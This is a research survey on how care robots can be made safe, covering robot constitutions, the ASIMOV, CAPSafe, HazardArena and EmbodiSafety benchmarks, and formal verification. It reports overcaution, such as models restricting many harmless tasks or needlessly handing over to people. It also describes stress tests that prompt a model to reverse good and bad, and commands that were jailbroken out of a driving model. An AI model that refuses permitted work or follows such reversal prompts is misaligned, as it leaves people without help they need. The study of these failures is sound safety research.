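In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. In a small simulated world, people become thirsty and ask for water, and a "child" network has two steps to bring it. The child can also earn points from a task of its own. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the child has to replace it first. A "mother" network blocks harmful actions and teaches the child to score how acceptable each action is for the person it affects, then leaves.

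Balogh proves that a network won't learn to care if its objective and inputs don't depend on what happens to the other person. Swapping the labels for harmful and harmless outcomes wouldn't change its learning at all. Concern for others therefore has to be supplied from outside, as evolution presumably supplied it for children.

How this concern is built into the network also matters. One option is to multiply each action's value to the network by its acceptability score. If bringing water is worth 3 points and has a score of 1, while carrying on with the task has a score of 0.2, the network will ignore the thirsty person as soon as the task is worth more than 15 points (15 × 0.2 = 3). Balogh instead uses a veto, which excludes actions with a score below 0.5 whenever a better one is available, so no reward, however large, can override the veto. In a version that also involved speech, networks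 with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

This supports LeCun's version more than Hinton's. The network kept acting acceptably, whatever it stood to gain, because the veto restricted its choices and a protected learning rule preserved its scores. Balogh has no general result on whether such a network would choose to keep the mechanism, as Hinton predicts his AI mothers would.

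The method would also do badly when the owner falls. It scores each action by the worst harm that could follow, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. The owner could break a bone under all three options, so all three would get the same score, and the robot would choose between them based on its own reward. If it earned points for keeping the soup in the bowl, it would not catch the owner, even though doing so would make a fracture much less likely.

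### Whether care needs biology

According to Boran's summary, the philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. He argues that machines could at best simulate caring, and that a simulation wouldn't guarantee how they behave once their incentives change.

One reply is that a robot needs only something that does the same job, as the coupling did for Yoshida and Man's simulated agents. Thagard may be right if he means that no machine can really care, but a machine could be safe without caring in that sense.

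The worry about changing incentives is harder to answer. A mother's attachment is partly biological and she can't remove it overnight, whereas a company can retrain a robot in an afternoon to finish its rounds faster and weaken its response to distress without noticing. Some parents do neglect their children when money is short or they become addicted, but biology makes care fairly hard to remove, and a copy of its function would have to include that resistance. Balogh tries to build in this resistance with protected updates, for a world with 27 kinds of situation.

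### What follows from the human case

People are evidence that upbringing and feeling can restrain a creature capable of harm. But they are only one kind of creature, and their bodies, emotions and long childhoods evolved together. Engineers can copy only the parts that somebody has identified, and researchers still disagree, for example, about which traits of psychopathy best predict violence. A robot with designed empathy might lack whatever makes human empathy work, or a software update might remove it. The human example is a good reason to build such robots in a laboratory, but an owner can't use it to judge whether a household robot is reliable.

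## Specific rules or general principles: tests of robot constitutions

An owner can't predict how a robot will behave by comparing it with people, but if the robot follows written rules, the owner can read them, and researchers can measure how well the robot applies them. Robots have only recently been able to follow rules as loosely worded as Asimov's. Sermanet and colleagues recall that roboticists said in 2009 that they could not build the Three Laws into a robot because the laws were in English. Winfield and Vanderelst had to translate the laws into distances and scores. A language model can work with the English directly, so a developer only has to put the rules in its prompt. The developer still has to choose between a few general principles, which leave most decisions to the model's judgement, and a long list of specific instructions.

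### AutoRT's hand-written rules

Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, used a robot constitution in four Google office buildings, where 53 robots collected data for robot learning over seven months. One model described what a robot's camera showed, and a language model proposed tasks involving the objects in view. A language model then checked each proposal and either rejected it or assigned it to a suitable controller, which could be a human operating the robot remotely. The prompts for both proposing and checking tasks contained the constitution.

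Its foundational rules are Asimov's laws with two changes. Ahn and colleagues removed the part of the First Law about harm through inaction, because their robots could do so little. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, because people might ask for tasks that would endanger the robots. Three safety rules forbid tasks involving living things, sharp objects or electrical devices. Two more rules cover the robot's physical limits, as it has one arm and must not lift anything heavier than a book.

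The ban on sharp objects requires much less judgement than the ban on injuring people, because the model doesn't have to work out what would injure someone. But it also excludes harmless tasks. The checking model rejected a proposal to cut a piece of paper with scissors under this rule. That hardly matters for a robot collecting practice data, but it would make a kitchen robot much less useful, because the robot couldn't handle knives.

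Ahn and colleagues tested the constitution by setting up five scenes containing things the robots should leave alone, such as people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. The table shows the share of proposed tasks that were safe and feasible.

| Prompt for proposing tasks | Before checking | After checking against the constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for unsafe tasks | 27% of 49 | 87% of 15 |
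| Contains no rules | 18% of 50 | 57% of 14 |
| Contains the constitution | 70% of 50 | 83% of 30 |

The constitution made a large difference at either step, but about one in six of the tasks that passed both steps was unsuitable. In a separate sample of 64 scenes, the models proposed 259 tasks, of which 31 should have been rejected. The check rejected 17 of these, along with 28 acceptable tasks. Human operators refused the 14 it missed.

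Ahn and colleagues combined the constitution with other protections. The robots paused when the force on their joints exceeded a limit, a supervisor kept them in sight unless their workspace was fenced off, and staff removed dangerous objects from the rooms beforehand. The researchers acknowledge that a model might not follow its prompt. Their results show that written rules can improve a robot's choice of tasks, but do not show how safe the robot would have been without the other protections.

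### Writing rules from imagined accidents

The AutoRT rules covered only hazards the researchers had thought of. Sermanet and colleagues wanted broader coverage, so they used models to generate examples of hazards and write the rules.

Sermanet and colleagues started with images of ordinary homes and offices from cameras on robots and on people's heads. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested a change that would make a scene dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then generated several roles for the robot in that scene, good, bad and neutral instructions for each role, and rules to prevent the bad outcomes. The chainsaw image led to a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. They compare this process to nightmares, which may help people rehearse for rare dangers.

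This produces thousands of overlapping rules. A program merges them by going through the list and adding a rule to the constitution only if it isn't already covered there and creates no ethical conflict.

The last step is to amend each rule using counterexamples. A language model generates a situation in which following the rule would be wrong, then rewrites the rule to deal with it. The program repeats this until the model finds no more counterexamples or reaches a set number of rounds. For Asimov's First Law, the model generated the case of a robot surgeon that refuses to perform a life-saving operation because cutting the patient would injure them. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead of avoiding all injury.

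Amendments can make a constitution very long. Ten rounds of amendments expanded one set of 128 merged rules from 12,520 characters to 297,982, or roughly 50,000 words. The average rule grew from about 98 characters to about 2,300. The rules also became more general, because each counterexample added a consideration that applied beyond the original scene, so the long texts in this research aren't simply lists of narrow prohibitions.

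### Comparing 339 constitutions

Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions on the ASIMOV Benchmark, their collection of questions about whether an instruction is desirable in a given situation. Some questions include images, while others describe accidents or ethical dilemmas in words. The alignment rate is the share of instructions on which the model's verdict matches the human label, so guessing scores about 50%.

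The researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in two modes. In the normal mode, it answered the questions as usual. In the reversed mode, they prompted it to treat good as bad and bad as good but still strictly follow its constitution, if it had one. This was meant to show how much of the performance comes from the constitution and how much from the model's own judgement.

| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Reversed |
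|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| "Good person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| Nine principles from Anthropic | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% |
| 128 rules from images | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% |
| 128 rules from science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

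Before its amendment, the "good person" constitution had only two lines, which told the robot to do what a good person would do and not to do what a good person would not. Sermanet and colleagues adapted the nine principles from earlier research at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The principles are about serving humanity's interests and don't mention specific hazards.

In normal mode, short general texts did about as well as the longest one. Even "Do no harm" scored 86.3%. That text gives the model almost no new information, so the score is probably due mostly to the model itself. When the prompt reversed the model's idea of good, the score fell 27.5 points with the "good person" text but only 6.8 with the longest text. This makes sense because a model needs to know what goodness is to imagine a good person, but not to apply a rule such as "do not exit the fenced area".

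The headline figure for the best constitution, 84.3%, is the average of its normal and reversed scores, so it is not directly comparable with the 83.6% for the model without a constitution, which covers only the normal mode. This constitution, the longest at nearly 300,000 characters, improved the normal score by 4.1 points and the reversed score by 47.3.

Shorter texts came fairly close. The unamended rules that Gemini had derived from its knowledge of science fiction averaged 81.7%, with about a seventeenth as many characters. A person can read them in a quarter of an hour, which matters because people can't meaningfully approve a constitution they haven't read. A care robot may also lack the time to process a prompt as long as a novel.

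### When amendments help

Amendments improved the generated constitutions but made Asimov's laws worse. The table gives the average of the normal and reversed scores after different numbers of rounds.

| Rounds of amendments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Laws | 75.1% | 69.7% | 71.9% | 68.3% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules from images | 68.7% | 76.9% | 77.9% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| 128 rules from images | 74.5% | 72.5% | 79.2% | 80.5% | 84.3% |

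A likely explanation is that some exceptions guide the model's judgement, while others leave more to it. A rule about handling spills improves when it says what to do if somebody is lying in the liquid. The First Law bans injury outright, but an amendment about minimising overall harm lets the model decide which injuries are worth causing. A model that has reversed good and bad can exploit that freedom. This would also explain why the amended laws lost more in reversed mode than in normal mode, although Sermanet and colleagues did not test this.

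Before any amendments, Asimov's three laws did slightly better than 128 rules drawn from everyday scenes, so specificity alone did not make a constitution robust. Many of the generated rules are vague, though, such as one requiring the robot to strive to understand its environment.

### How far to trust the reversed scores

The comparison with the model that had no constitution is not quite fair, because that model answered a different question. Gemini judged whether an instruction was undesirable when it had no constitution, and whether the instruction violated the constitution when it had one. Sermanet and colleagues point out that the first question is more ambiguous and that a command to reverse good and bad affects it more directly.

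One of their control texts consists of the sentence "There are no rules to follow", which no instruction can violate. A model that went strictly by this text would answer "no violation" every time and get the same score in both modes. Gemini scored 64.8% in normal mode and 37.7% in reversed mode, so it was still using its own sense of good and bad. Changing the question therefore didn't by itself protect the model from the reversal, and the stronger constitutions must have contributed something. But the scores with a constitution also partly reflect the model's own judgement.

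The reversal is also a mild kind of failure. If Gemini had reversed every answer, its score without a constitution would have dropped to 16.4%. It dropped only to 33.6%, so the model did not fully comply. More importantly, the prompt told the model to have bad values but obey its constitution faithfully. A model that an attacker has taken over, or that has learned bad habits in training, might ignore the constitution or deliberately misread it. The reversed scores show that detailed rules can make up for bad judgement in a model that still tries to follow them.

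Sermanet and colleagues also tested Gemini on seven dangerous commands for a self-driving car that other researchers had tricked a model into producing. With Asimov's laws, including the Zeroth Law, Gemini identified five of the seven, and after five rounds of amendments to the laws it identified all seven. But it also identified all seven without a constitution when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and reminded it that the situation was real. The test included no safe commands, so a checker that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. Sermanet and colleagues suggest running such checks in a separate "safety brain".

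### The injury questions and the limits of the data

One part of the benchmark is based on reports from emergency departments in American hospitals. For this part, Sermanet and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, but only in normal mode.

| Constitution | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 90.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 87.6% | 92.0% |
| Six rules from images | 94.7% | 93.2% |

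The Three Laws lowered Gemini's score and raised GPT-4 Turbo's, so a constitution that works well with one model may not work with another. A manufacturer that replaces the model in its robots would have to retest even an unchanged constitution. However, people labelled only 163 instructions in this part, so differences of one or two percentage points, or two to four answers, could easily be due to chance.

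The best text here was one of the shortest, with six rules that Gemini had written from images of homes and offices. The rules helped both models even though Gemini had not used the hospital reports to write them. This supports generated rules more strongly than the longest text's record score does, because the rules helped with a kind of question they were not based on.

The full benchmark has 1,140 human labels. If each counts equally, a score of around 85% has a margin of error of about plus or minus two points. Most of the differences between the better constitutions in normal mode fall within that margin, but those in reversed mode are mostly too large to be due to chance. Luck probably also raised the best of the 339 scores somewhat, because the researchers chose the winner using the same questions they scored it on.

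Gemini wrote most of the questions and rules and drafted the labels, which people then checked and corrected. Its rules may therefore suit the questions unusually well. In the largest set of image questions, which supplied 789 of the human labels, the verdict was often clear without the image, so those questions are a weak test of whether a model understands images. Above all, the models judged written instructions and did not carry any of them out.

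Sermanet and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version at the 2025 Conference on Robot Learning, with the same top score of 84.3%. GPT-4 Turbo first appeared in 2023 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. Current models may need less help from a constitution, or may refuse to reverse good and bad. Google DeepMind has since released newer tests. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* introduced ASIMOV-2.0, and ASIMOV-Agentic came with Gemini Robotics 2, according to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots.

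### A banana, an egg and a door handle

Specific rules protect against poor judgement, but a model also needs judgement to apply them sensibly. In a live demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues connected Gemini to a video call and asked whether it could use a knife on the object on a cutting board. When the object was a hand, Gemini correctly said that this would violate the rule against harming living things. When it was a banana, Gemini allowed the cut once and forbade it another time because the banana was fragile. It also refused to cut an egg because it considered it a living thing.

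The researchers treat the banana as a failure of common sense but the egg as a moral question, since some people do object to using animals for food. That seems fair, but it means the same rule should lead to different behaviour in different kitchens. Another generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. This would make a household robot nearly useless, though a hospital might want a similar restriction. Sermanet and colleagues therefore want people to edit the generated rules for each place rather than adopt a universal constitution, and they offer their own examples for research only.

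They also argue that a robot needs a constitution even if a model can write one from what it already knows, because people can use a shared text to hold different models to the same standard, including small, fast models that may lack that knowledge. When a model rejects an instruction, it can cite the rule, and people can then change that rule. These advantages don't depend on a higher alignment rate, but they are much greater for a text of a few pages than for one of 50,000 words.

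### Anthropic's case for judgement

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and explains the reasons for the rules it does include. It keeps absolute prohibitions for a few catastrophic cases. Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable and transparent, make violations easier to spot, and don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly can do harm when they no longer serve their purpose. Anthropic also worries that training a model to follow a narrow rule even where it doesn't help anyone could teach the model something bad about itself, for example that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. This worry applies less to the robot constitutions in these experiments, because they were only in the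 prompt and did not change the model. The other reasons for favouring judgement, which the banana example illustrates, apply to robots as much as to chatbots.

### Which constitution would catch the owner?

Under AutoRT's rules, the robot would stand still while the owner fell, with an expected harm of 3.0. The rules forbid tasks involving living things, and they no longer include the First Law's ban on allowing harm through inaction, which might have justified an exception.

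A 306-line constitution that Gemini summarised from 765 image-based rules forbids the robot to drop objects from a height or swing its arm at high speed near anyone, and requires it to move slowly and predictably around people. Each rule is usually sensible, but together they rule out dropping the soup and making the catch. A robot that followed them literally would put the soup down first, with an expected harm of 2.5. Another generated text, with 64 rules, requires the robot to put other people's safety before its own goals but also to obtain consent before doing anything. Since the rules aren't ranked, the model has to decide which matters more, so even a long constitution may depend on the model's judgement.

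With the "good person" text, a model with sound judgement makes the catch, and the expected harm is 0.9. Suppose a model with poor judgement stands still, for an expected harm of 3.0. If the model's judgement is sound with probability p, the expected harm is 3.0 − 2.1p, which is lower than the 2.5 under the literal rules when p is above about 24%. In this emergency, a model with a general principle can therefore do less harm than one that reliably follows the wrong specific rules, even if its judgement is usually poor.

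The benchmark gives a different result for everyday instructions. If q is the chance that the model's sense of good and bad is reversed, the expected alignment rate is 88.8 − 27.5q for the "good person" text and 87.7 − 6.8q for the longest generated text. The two are equal when q is about 5%, so a developer should choose the "good person" text only if they think the chance of reversal is lower than that. This threshold is very rough, because the 1.1-point difference in normal mode could be due to chance. The ranking of the 339 constitutions gives both modes equal weight, as if the model's values were reversed half the time. That is far too pessimistic for a model a company would put in a home, and it favours long texts.

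A designer doesn't have to choose between the two texts, because the amending process looks for counterexamples such as a fall. When the model searches for cases where the rule against dropping things would do harm, it may find the case of a person falling and add an exception. If it misses that case, a carer can add the exception, provided the list is short enough to read.

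## Do robots recognise danger and act on it?

A written exception for falls helps only if the robot detects that its owner is falling and then catches them. The other proposals depend on the same two steps. A consequence engine has to detect the person near the hole, and a robot coupled to its owner has to detect the owner's distress before its own state can worsen.

Suppose the care robot notices 90% of falls, catches its owner in half of those, and otherwise stands still. It then catches its owner in 45% of all falls, and the expected harm to the owner is 3.0 − 0.45 × 2.1, or about 2.06. Perfect perception would lower this only to 1.95, whereas acting on every fall it already notices would lower it to 1.11. Noticing falls and acting on them are therefore worth measuring separately.

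### Recognising danger in text and video

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a successor to the ASIMOV Benchmark. Its injury test has 319 short scenarios that a model generated from American hospital reports. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the robot could respond by telling her. The model being tested has to predict which injury is most likely, how severe it would be, and how the response would change the danger.

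The three leading models in the comparison, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the likely injury in 92.3% of scenarios on average. They were worse at judging actions. The top scores were 74% for whether an action would increase or reduce the danger, and 66% for how severe the likely injury would be afterwards. Judging actions matters more for the care robot, because it could respond to the same danger either by catching the owner or by putting the soup down first.

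The video test uses 287 generated clips, 5 to 10 seconds long, in which a safe situation turns dangerous. Accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower than with text for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell less. The models also had to name the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and its answer was within half a second of the human raters' in 56% of clips. A robot that acts too late fails to prevent the injury, but one that acts too early may create a new danger, for example by dropping hot soup near someone who was only bending down. The models also judged finished clips, whereas a robot has to decide before it knows how the movement ends.

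Smaller models generally did worse, which is a problem for robots that need fast answers from an onboard computer. GPT-5-mini was 20% less accurate than GPT-5 at identifying the likely injury.

### What a particular body can handle

A robot also has to account for its own limits, such as being unable to hold a bowl and catch a person with the same hand. In the constraints test in ASIMOV-2.0, a model is given an image and a limit, such as a maximum weight of 20 kilograms, and must point to the objects it may handle. Pointing to even one forbidden object counts as a violation. On the 164 pairs of images and limits, violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. Limits that depended on the shape or type of the robot's gripper caused the most errors.

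In one example, friction has made part of a climbing rope glow, and the robot's instructions forbid touching anything hot from friction. The model that Jindal and colleagues started from correctly reasoned that it had to avoid touching the glowing section, but then pointed to that section when asked which items it could touch.

They then trained this model on 200 more pairs. The training examples showed it how to list every object in the image, mark whether each one met the limit, and point only to those that did. Further training by trial and error penalised it for pointing to forbidden objects. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of all the models, including the larger ones, and its reasoning was half as long. Its general pointing accuracy did not change significantly.

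The improvement from training counts against relying on instructions alone, because the untrained model had the same limits in its prompt. The instructions are still necessary, since the trained model gets its limits from them. The training examples came from the same process as the test, so the improvement may not extend to very different limits. Pointing at a rope is also much easier than moving an arm around it.

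### Hazards in a long plan

Earlier tests of robot planning focused on dangerous orders. On SafeAgentBench (2024), the most cautious agent refused only about 10% of hazardous tasks. AgentSafe (2025), whose tasks draw on Asimov's Three Laws, found that agents perceived hazards but still planned unsafely.

Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSafe*, tested agents on harmless orders in hazardous kitchens. An agent might have to heat a slice of potato when there is a metal spoon in the microwave and one of the potatoes has gone off. They took perception out of the test by giving the agent a written description of every object and its condition. In one part, the agent judges whether a single action is safe, with 500 safe and 500 unsafe examples. In the other, it writes a complete plan for one of 243 tasks, in rooms with an average of 96 objects and 12 potential hazards. A simulator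 carries out each plan and checks for hazards during and after the task.

The last four columns of the table show how often a plan completed the task without any hazard. "Guidelines" are written safety advice, and "examples" are plans that avoid hazards in similar tasks.

| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | No safety help | Guidelines | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 35.8% | 67.5% | 58.0% | 76.1% |
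| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 44.9% | 48.6% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 30.9% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.4% | 16.1% | 18.5% | 39.5% | 37.0% |

Farag and colleagues conclude that models can recognise unsafe actions in isolation but struggle to avoid them throughout a plan. Part of this gap arises because the chance of making at least one mistake grows with the number of hazards. A model with a 91.8% chance of avoiding each of 12 hazards has only a 36% chance of avoiding them all, if its mistakes are independent. With both kinds of help, about half of Qwen3-32B's plans were free of hazards, so it planned no worse than expected from its ability to recognise hazards.

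This doesn't explain the result for Gemini 3 Pro. The same calculation predicts that 91% of its plans would be hazard-free, but only 37% were without safety help. The model could identify nearly every hazard when asked about it, but overlooked many when asked to cook. When it also had to check its draft plan for hazards and revise it, 85% of its plans were hazard-free.

Written instructions can therefore close much of the gap in a strong model. But these guidelines summarised the same hazards that were in the test, and nobody could do that as well for an unfamiliar home. The two Qwen models gained almost nothing from guidelines and much more from examples. This favours teaching by demonstration, at least for weaker models, although the examples were only given in the prompt, not used for training.

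### When the arm carries on

Even a good plan can fail if the VLA that moves the robot doesn't distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of scenes that require nearly the same movement. For example, the robot might have to insert an object into a harmless slot in one scene and into a power socket in the other. If the robot can do the harmless task but doesn't do the dangerous one, clumsiness can't be the reason.

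Four vision-language-action models (VLAs) were trained only on safe demonstrations, then tested on ten pairs of tasks, each with a safe and a dangerous version. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. In one pouring task, the success rate of the π0 model rose from 0 to 24% in the safe version and from 0 to 18% in the version that endangered electronics. Chen and colleagues saw the same problem on a physical robot arm.

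They also recorded whether the robot came within 10 centimetres of the relevant object, reached a nearly irreversible position, or completed the task. A robot can fail at a dangerous task without being careful, for example by dropping a knife it was trying to hand to a baby.

These results count against the simplest form of developmental learning, in which a robot only imitates good behaviour. The robots learned from good examples how to pour, but not when to refrain. Supporters of developmental learning would add correction. Chen and colleagues tried something similar by mixing in an equal number of demonstrations in which the robot approaches a dangerous task and then withdraws. The robots learned to react to superficial cues, which failed when the safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike. The researchers also tried a separate vision-language model that could make the robot hold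 still, but this safeguard missed the dangers that the model failed to detect.

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight vision-language-action models on orders based on false assumptions, such as moving an object that wasn't there or doing something physically impossible. These orders aren't necessarily dangerous, but a sensible robot would stop. OpenVLA completed 78.7% of the valid tasks, and when the order made no sense, it still achieved the original task's goal 22.5% of the time. A newer model, π0.5, completed 94.5% of the valid tasks and achieved the original goal 77.2% of the time when the order made no sense.

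OpenVLA's lower figure mostly reflects failed attempts rather than caution. Hou and colleagues examined the cases in which a robot completed the valid task but failed after the order stopped making sense. In these failures, OpenVLA's arm still reduced its distance to the original object by about 69% as much as it had in the valid task, and its movements were only 37% less intense.

Hou and colleagues then added an instruction to check the order's assumptions and stop if they were false. This made a model called π0-FAST achieve the original goal 20.8 percentage points less often when the order made no sense, but it also completed 38.8 points fewer valid tasks. The instruction mostly disrupted the robot rather than making it more discerning. This is strong evidence against relying on instructions addressed to a VLA. It is much weaker evidence about instructions to an orchestrator, which processes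 language better and is where developers would normally put a constitution.

### Too much caution

A robot that refuses too much can also do harm. If it won't carry soup for a frail owner, the owner may have to carry it. Even the best recognisers raise false alarms. In CAPSafe, Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of unsafe actions but also classified 22.7% of safe ones as unsafe.

Besides proceeding or refusing, a model tested on *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) can ask a question, proceed with precautions, recover from a failure by itself, or hand over to a person. The test has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images. An answer counts as fully correct only if the model chooses the right type of response, identifies any danger, and proposes a workable next action.

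| Model | Fully correct, single image | Fully correct, sequence | Harmless tasks restricted, single image | Harmless tasks restricted, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 49.2% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 41.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3% | 13.1% | 1.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 52.2% | 27.4% | 17.4% | 71.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest among the sixteen models that Cui and colleagues had not trained themselves. It never went ahead with a request it should have refused, but it restricted nearly half of the harmless tasks with a single image. It chose the right type of response in 72.6% of all single-image tasks. In 69.6% it also identified the danger correctly, but in only 56.1% did it do both and propose a workable action. Once it had chosen the right type of response, it therefore seldom misunderstood the danger,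 but it more often failed to propose an action a robot could carry out.

GPT-6 Astra had a similar problem in sequences that called for precautions. Even when it chose the right response and identified the danger, its plan for handling the danger was inadequate 27.1% of the time. These are among the strongest models available, so the problem isn't limited to older systems. Some models made specifically for robots were much less safe. RoboBrain2.0-7B, for example, went ahead with 83.5% of the harmful requests in sequences.

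Cui and colleagues also trained two small models on 40,000 examples of safe decisions. After training, the larger one, Qwen3.5-4B, no longer went ahead with any harmful request. But it restricted 71.9% of harmless tasks in sequences. It also handed over to a person in 55.6% of the cases where it could have recovered from a failure by itself, up from 7.1%. Training can thus make a robot avoid danger by making it act less often. If a care robot were alone with a falling owner, the person it called would arrive too late.

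The evidence is limited because the images came from generated videos, no robot moved, and another model, GPT-5, graded the explanations and actions. GPT-5 did agree with human experts on about 93% of the answers the experts checked.

In the running case, false alarms can harm the owner. Suppose that while carrying soup, the robot sees 1,000 ordinary movements, such as sitting down or bending over, for every real fall. If it mistakes 1% of them for falls, it makes ten needless catches. Each carries a 20% risk of a scald, or 0.4 points of harm, so the ten add up to 4.0 points. Catching the owner in the one real fall prevents only 2.1 points. The robot does more good than harm only if it mistakes fewer than about 1 in 190 ordinary movements for a fall. The models in these tests misjudged harmless tasks far more often than that, though they were not judging falls. If the soup were in a sealed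 container, the robot could react to weaker signs of a fall.

### The orchestrator as a safeguard

ASIMOV-Agentic, the benchmark that came with Gemini Robotics 2, tests the orchestrator's judgement. According to Parada, it measures whether the orchestrator refuses unsafe calls to the VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person to step in when it is uncertain. A safeguard here makes sense because a VLA that can't tell a harmless slot from a power socket does no damage if the orchestrator never sends it to the socket. But the orchestrator also has to keep monitoring the scene after the movement begins, since a child may reach for the socket halfway through.

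Hansen and Xu report that, in Google DeepMind's own tests, the new orchestrator did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety limits and detecting people nearby. In the orchestrator's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work. This includes healthcare, transportation and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. The exclusion would probably cover a robot that carries hot soup to a frail person. The reported progress therefore justifies studying such an orchestrator in a laboratory, but not relying on it to catch someone.

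### Would aversion close the gap?

A written rule affects a robot's behaviour only if the model applies it at the right moment. Supporters of developmental learning and affective design hope that danger will change the robot's behaviour automatically, even if nobody mentions it. They would expect failures like Gemini 3 Pro's unsafe plans from a system that has knowledge about harm but no stake in avoiding it.

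In Yoshida and Man's simulations, coupling led agents to act on a need that agents without it observed but mostly ignored. In a kitchen, however, a robot's internal state would change only if the robot first recognised the danger. If it mistakes a power socket for a harmless slot, it will have no aversion to the socket, however strong the coupling. Affective design could therefore help a robot act on what it recognises, but it would not make up for poor recognition. A strong aversion might also produce the same excessive caution as Cui and colleagues' training.

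None of these benchmarks compares rules, training and artificial feeling directly, but HazardArena's paired scenes would suit such a comparison. Researchers could give one copy of a robot a written rule, train another with corrections, and link a third copy's internal state to the harm it predicts. They would have to count how often each copy completed the safe tasks as well as the dangerous ones, because a copy that had just become clumsier would otherwise look safer.

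## What can be checked, and how the approaches are combined

Paired scenes, like every benchmark, show only how a robot behaves in situations that researchers chose, but its owner also needs to know how it will behave in others. If a robot decides by explicit rules, a computer can sometimes check every case that could arise under them, whereas the makers of a robot that has learned its behaviour can only run trials and estimate how often it will fail.

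### Proving what the rules will choose

Model checking automatically searches every possible run of a program for one that violates a stated property. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds in every run. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied it to the consequence engine from Winfield's e-pucks in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). They rewrote the engine in Java, because their checker works on Java programs, and replaced the arena with a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

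They proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that the humans stay out of the hole, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and a human, and the robot would fall in on the way. They did prove a narrower property, that if the robot believes a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that this human has fallen in.

A second checker, which calculates probabilities, showed that one human never fell into the hole and the second did in about 72% of runs. This happened because the robot always started by moving to the safe square nearest its goal, before either human was visibly in danger, which put the hole between the robot and the second human. The grid is too crude for these figures to apply to the e-pucks, but the search exposed a weakness that would be easy to miss when reading the code.

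The three researchers then checked the engine by itself. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. There are 16 combinations per action and 65,536 for all four. In every case, the engine chose an action that put the human in the hole only when all four actions did.

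The NAO robot that followed all three of Asimov's laws used a scoring formula that gave no such guarantee. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, instead built an ethical layer that decides by explicit logical rules. Dennis and Fisher describe how the checker went through every way two or three tasks could compare under each law. It confirmed that the robot breaks the Third Law only if every alternative breaks the First or Second.

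### Why the proof stops at the sensors

All these results concern what a program decides, given what it believes. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues chose this limit deliberately in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013). They prove that the program never believes something bad happens, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. The checker feeds the program every possible combination of sensor reports, so nobody has to model the outside world. Such a model would need many assumptions, which users might never find out about. However, the proof doesn't cover a wrong sensor report or an arm that fails to carry out the decision. Bremner and colleagues say they can show that a robot acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing.

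The check takes none of the robot's time during a fall. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that the checker runs beforehand, on the same code that the robot will use.

A designer could prove that the care robot tries to catch its owner whenever it believes that the owner is falling and within reach. But the proof doesn't cover falls that the robot doesn't notice, because information about them never reaches the rules.

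A robot may also notice the fall and misclassify it. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, propose instilling values in a model from the start of its training, in the spirit of Turing's child machine. A small program checks the model's proposed actions against ranked properties. In their example, protecting life has a priority of 100, avoiding serious harm 90 and respecting autonomy 70. An action either violates a property or doesn't, and the program ranks actions strictly by priority. If two actions tie at every level, the program reports the tie, which a teacher can turn into a new lesson. Drechsler and Plump have written the checking program but only outlined how the model would be trained.

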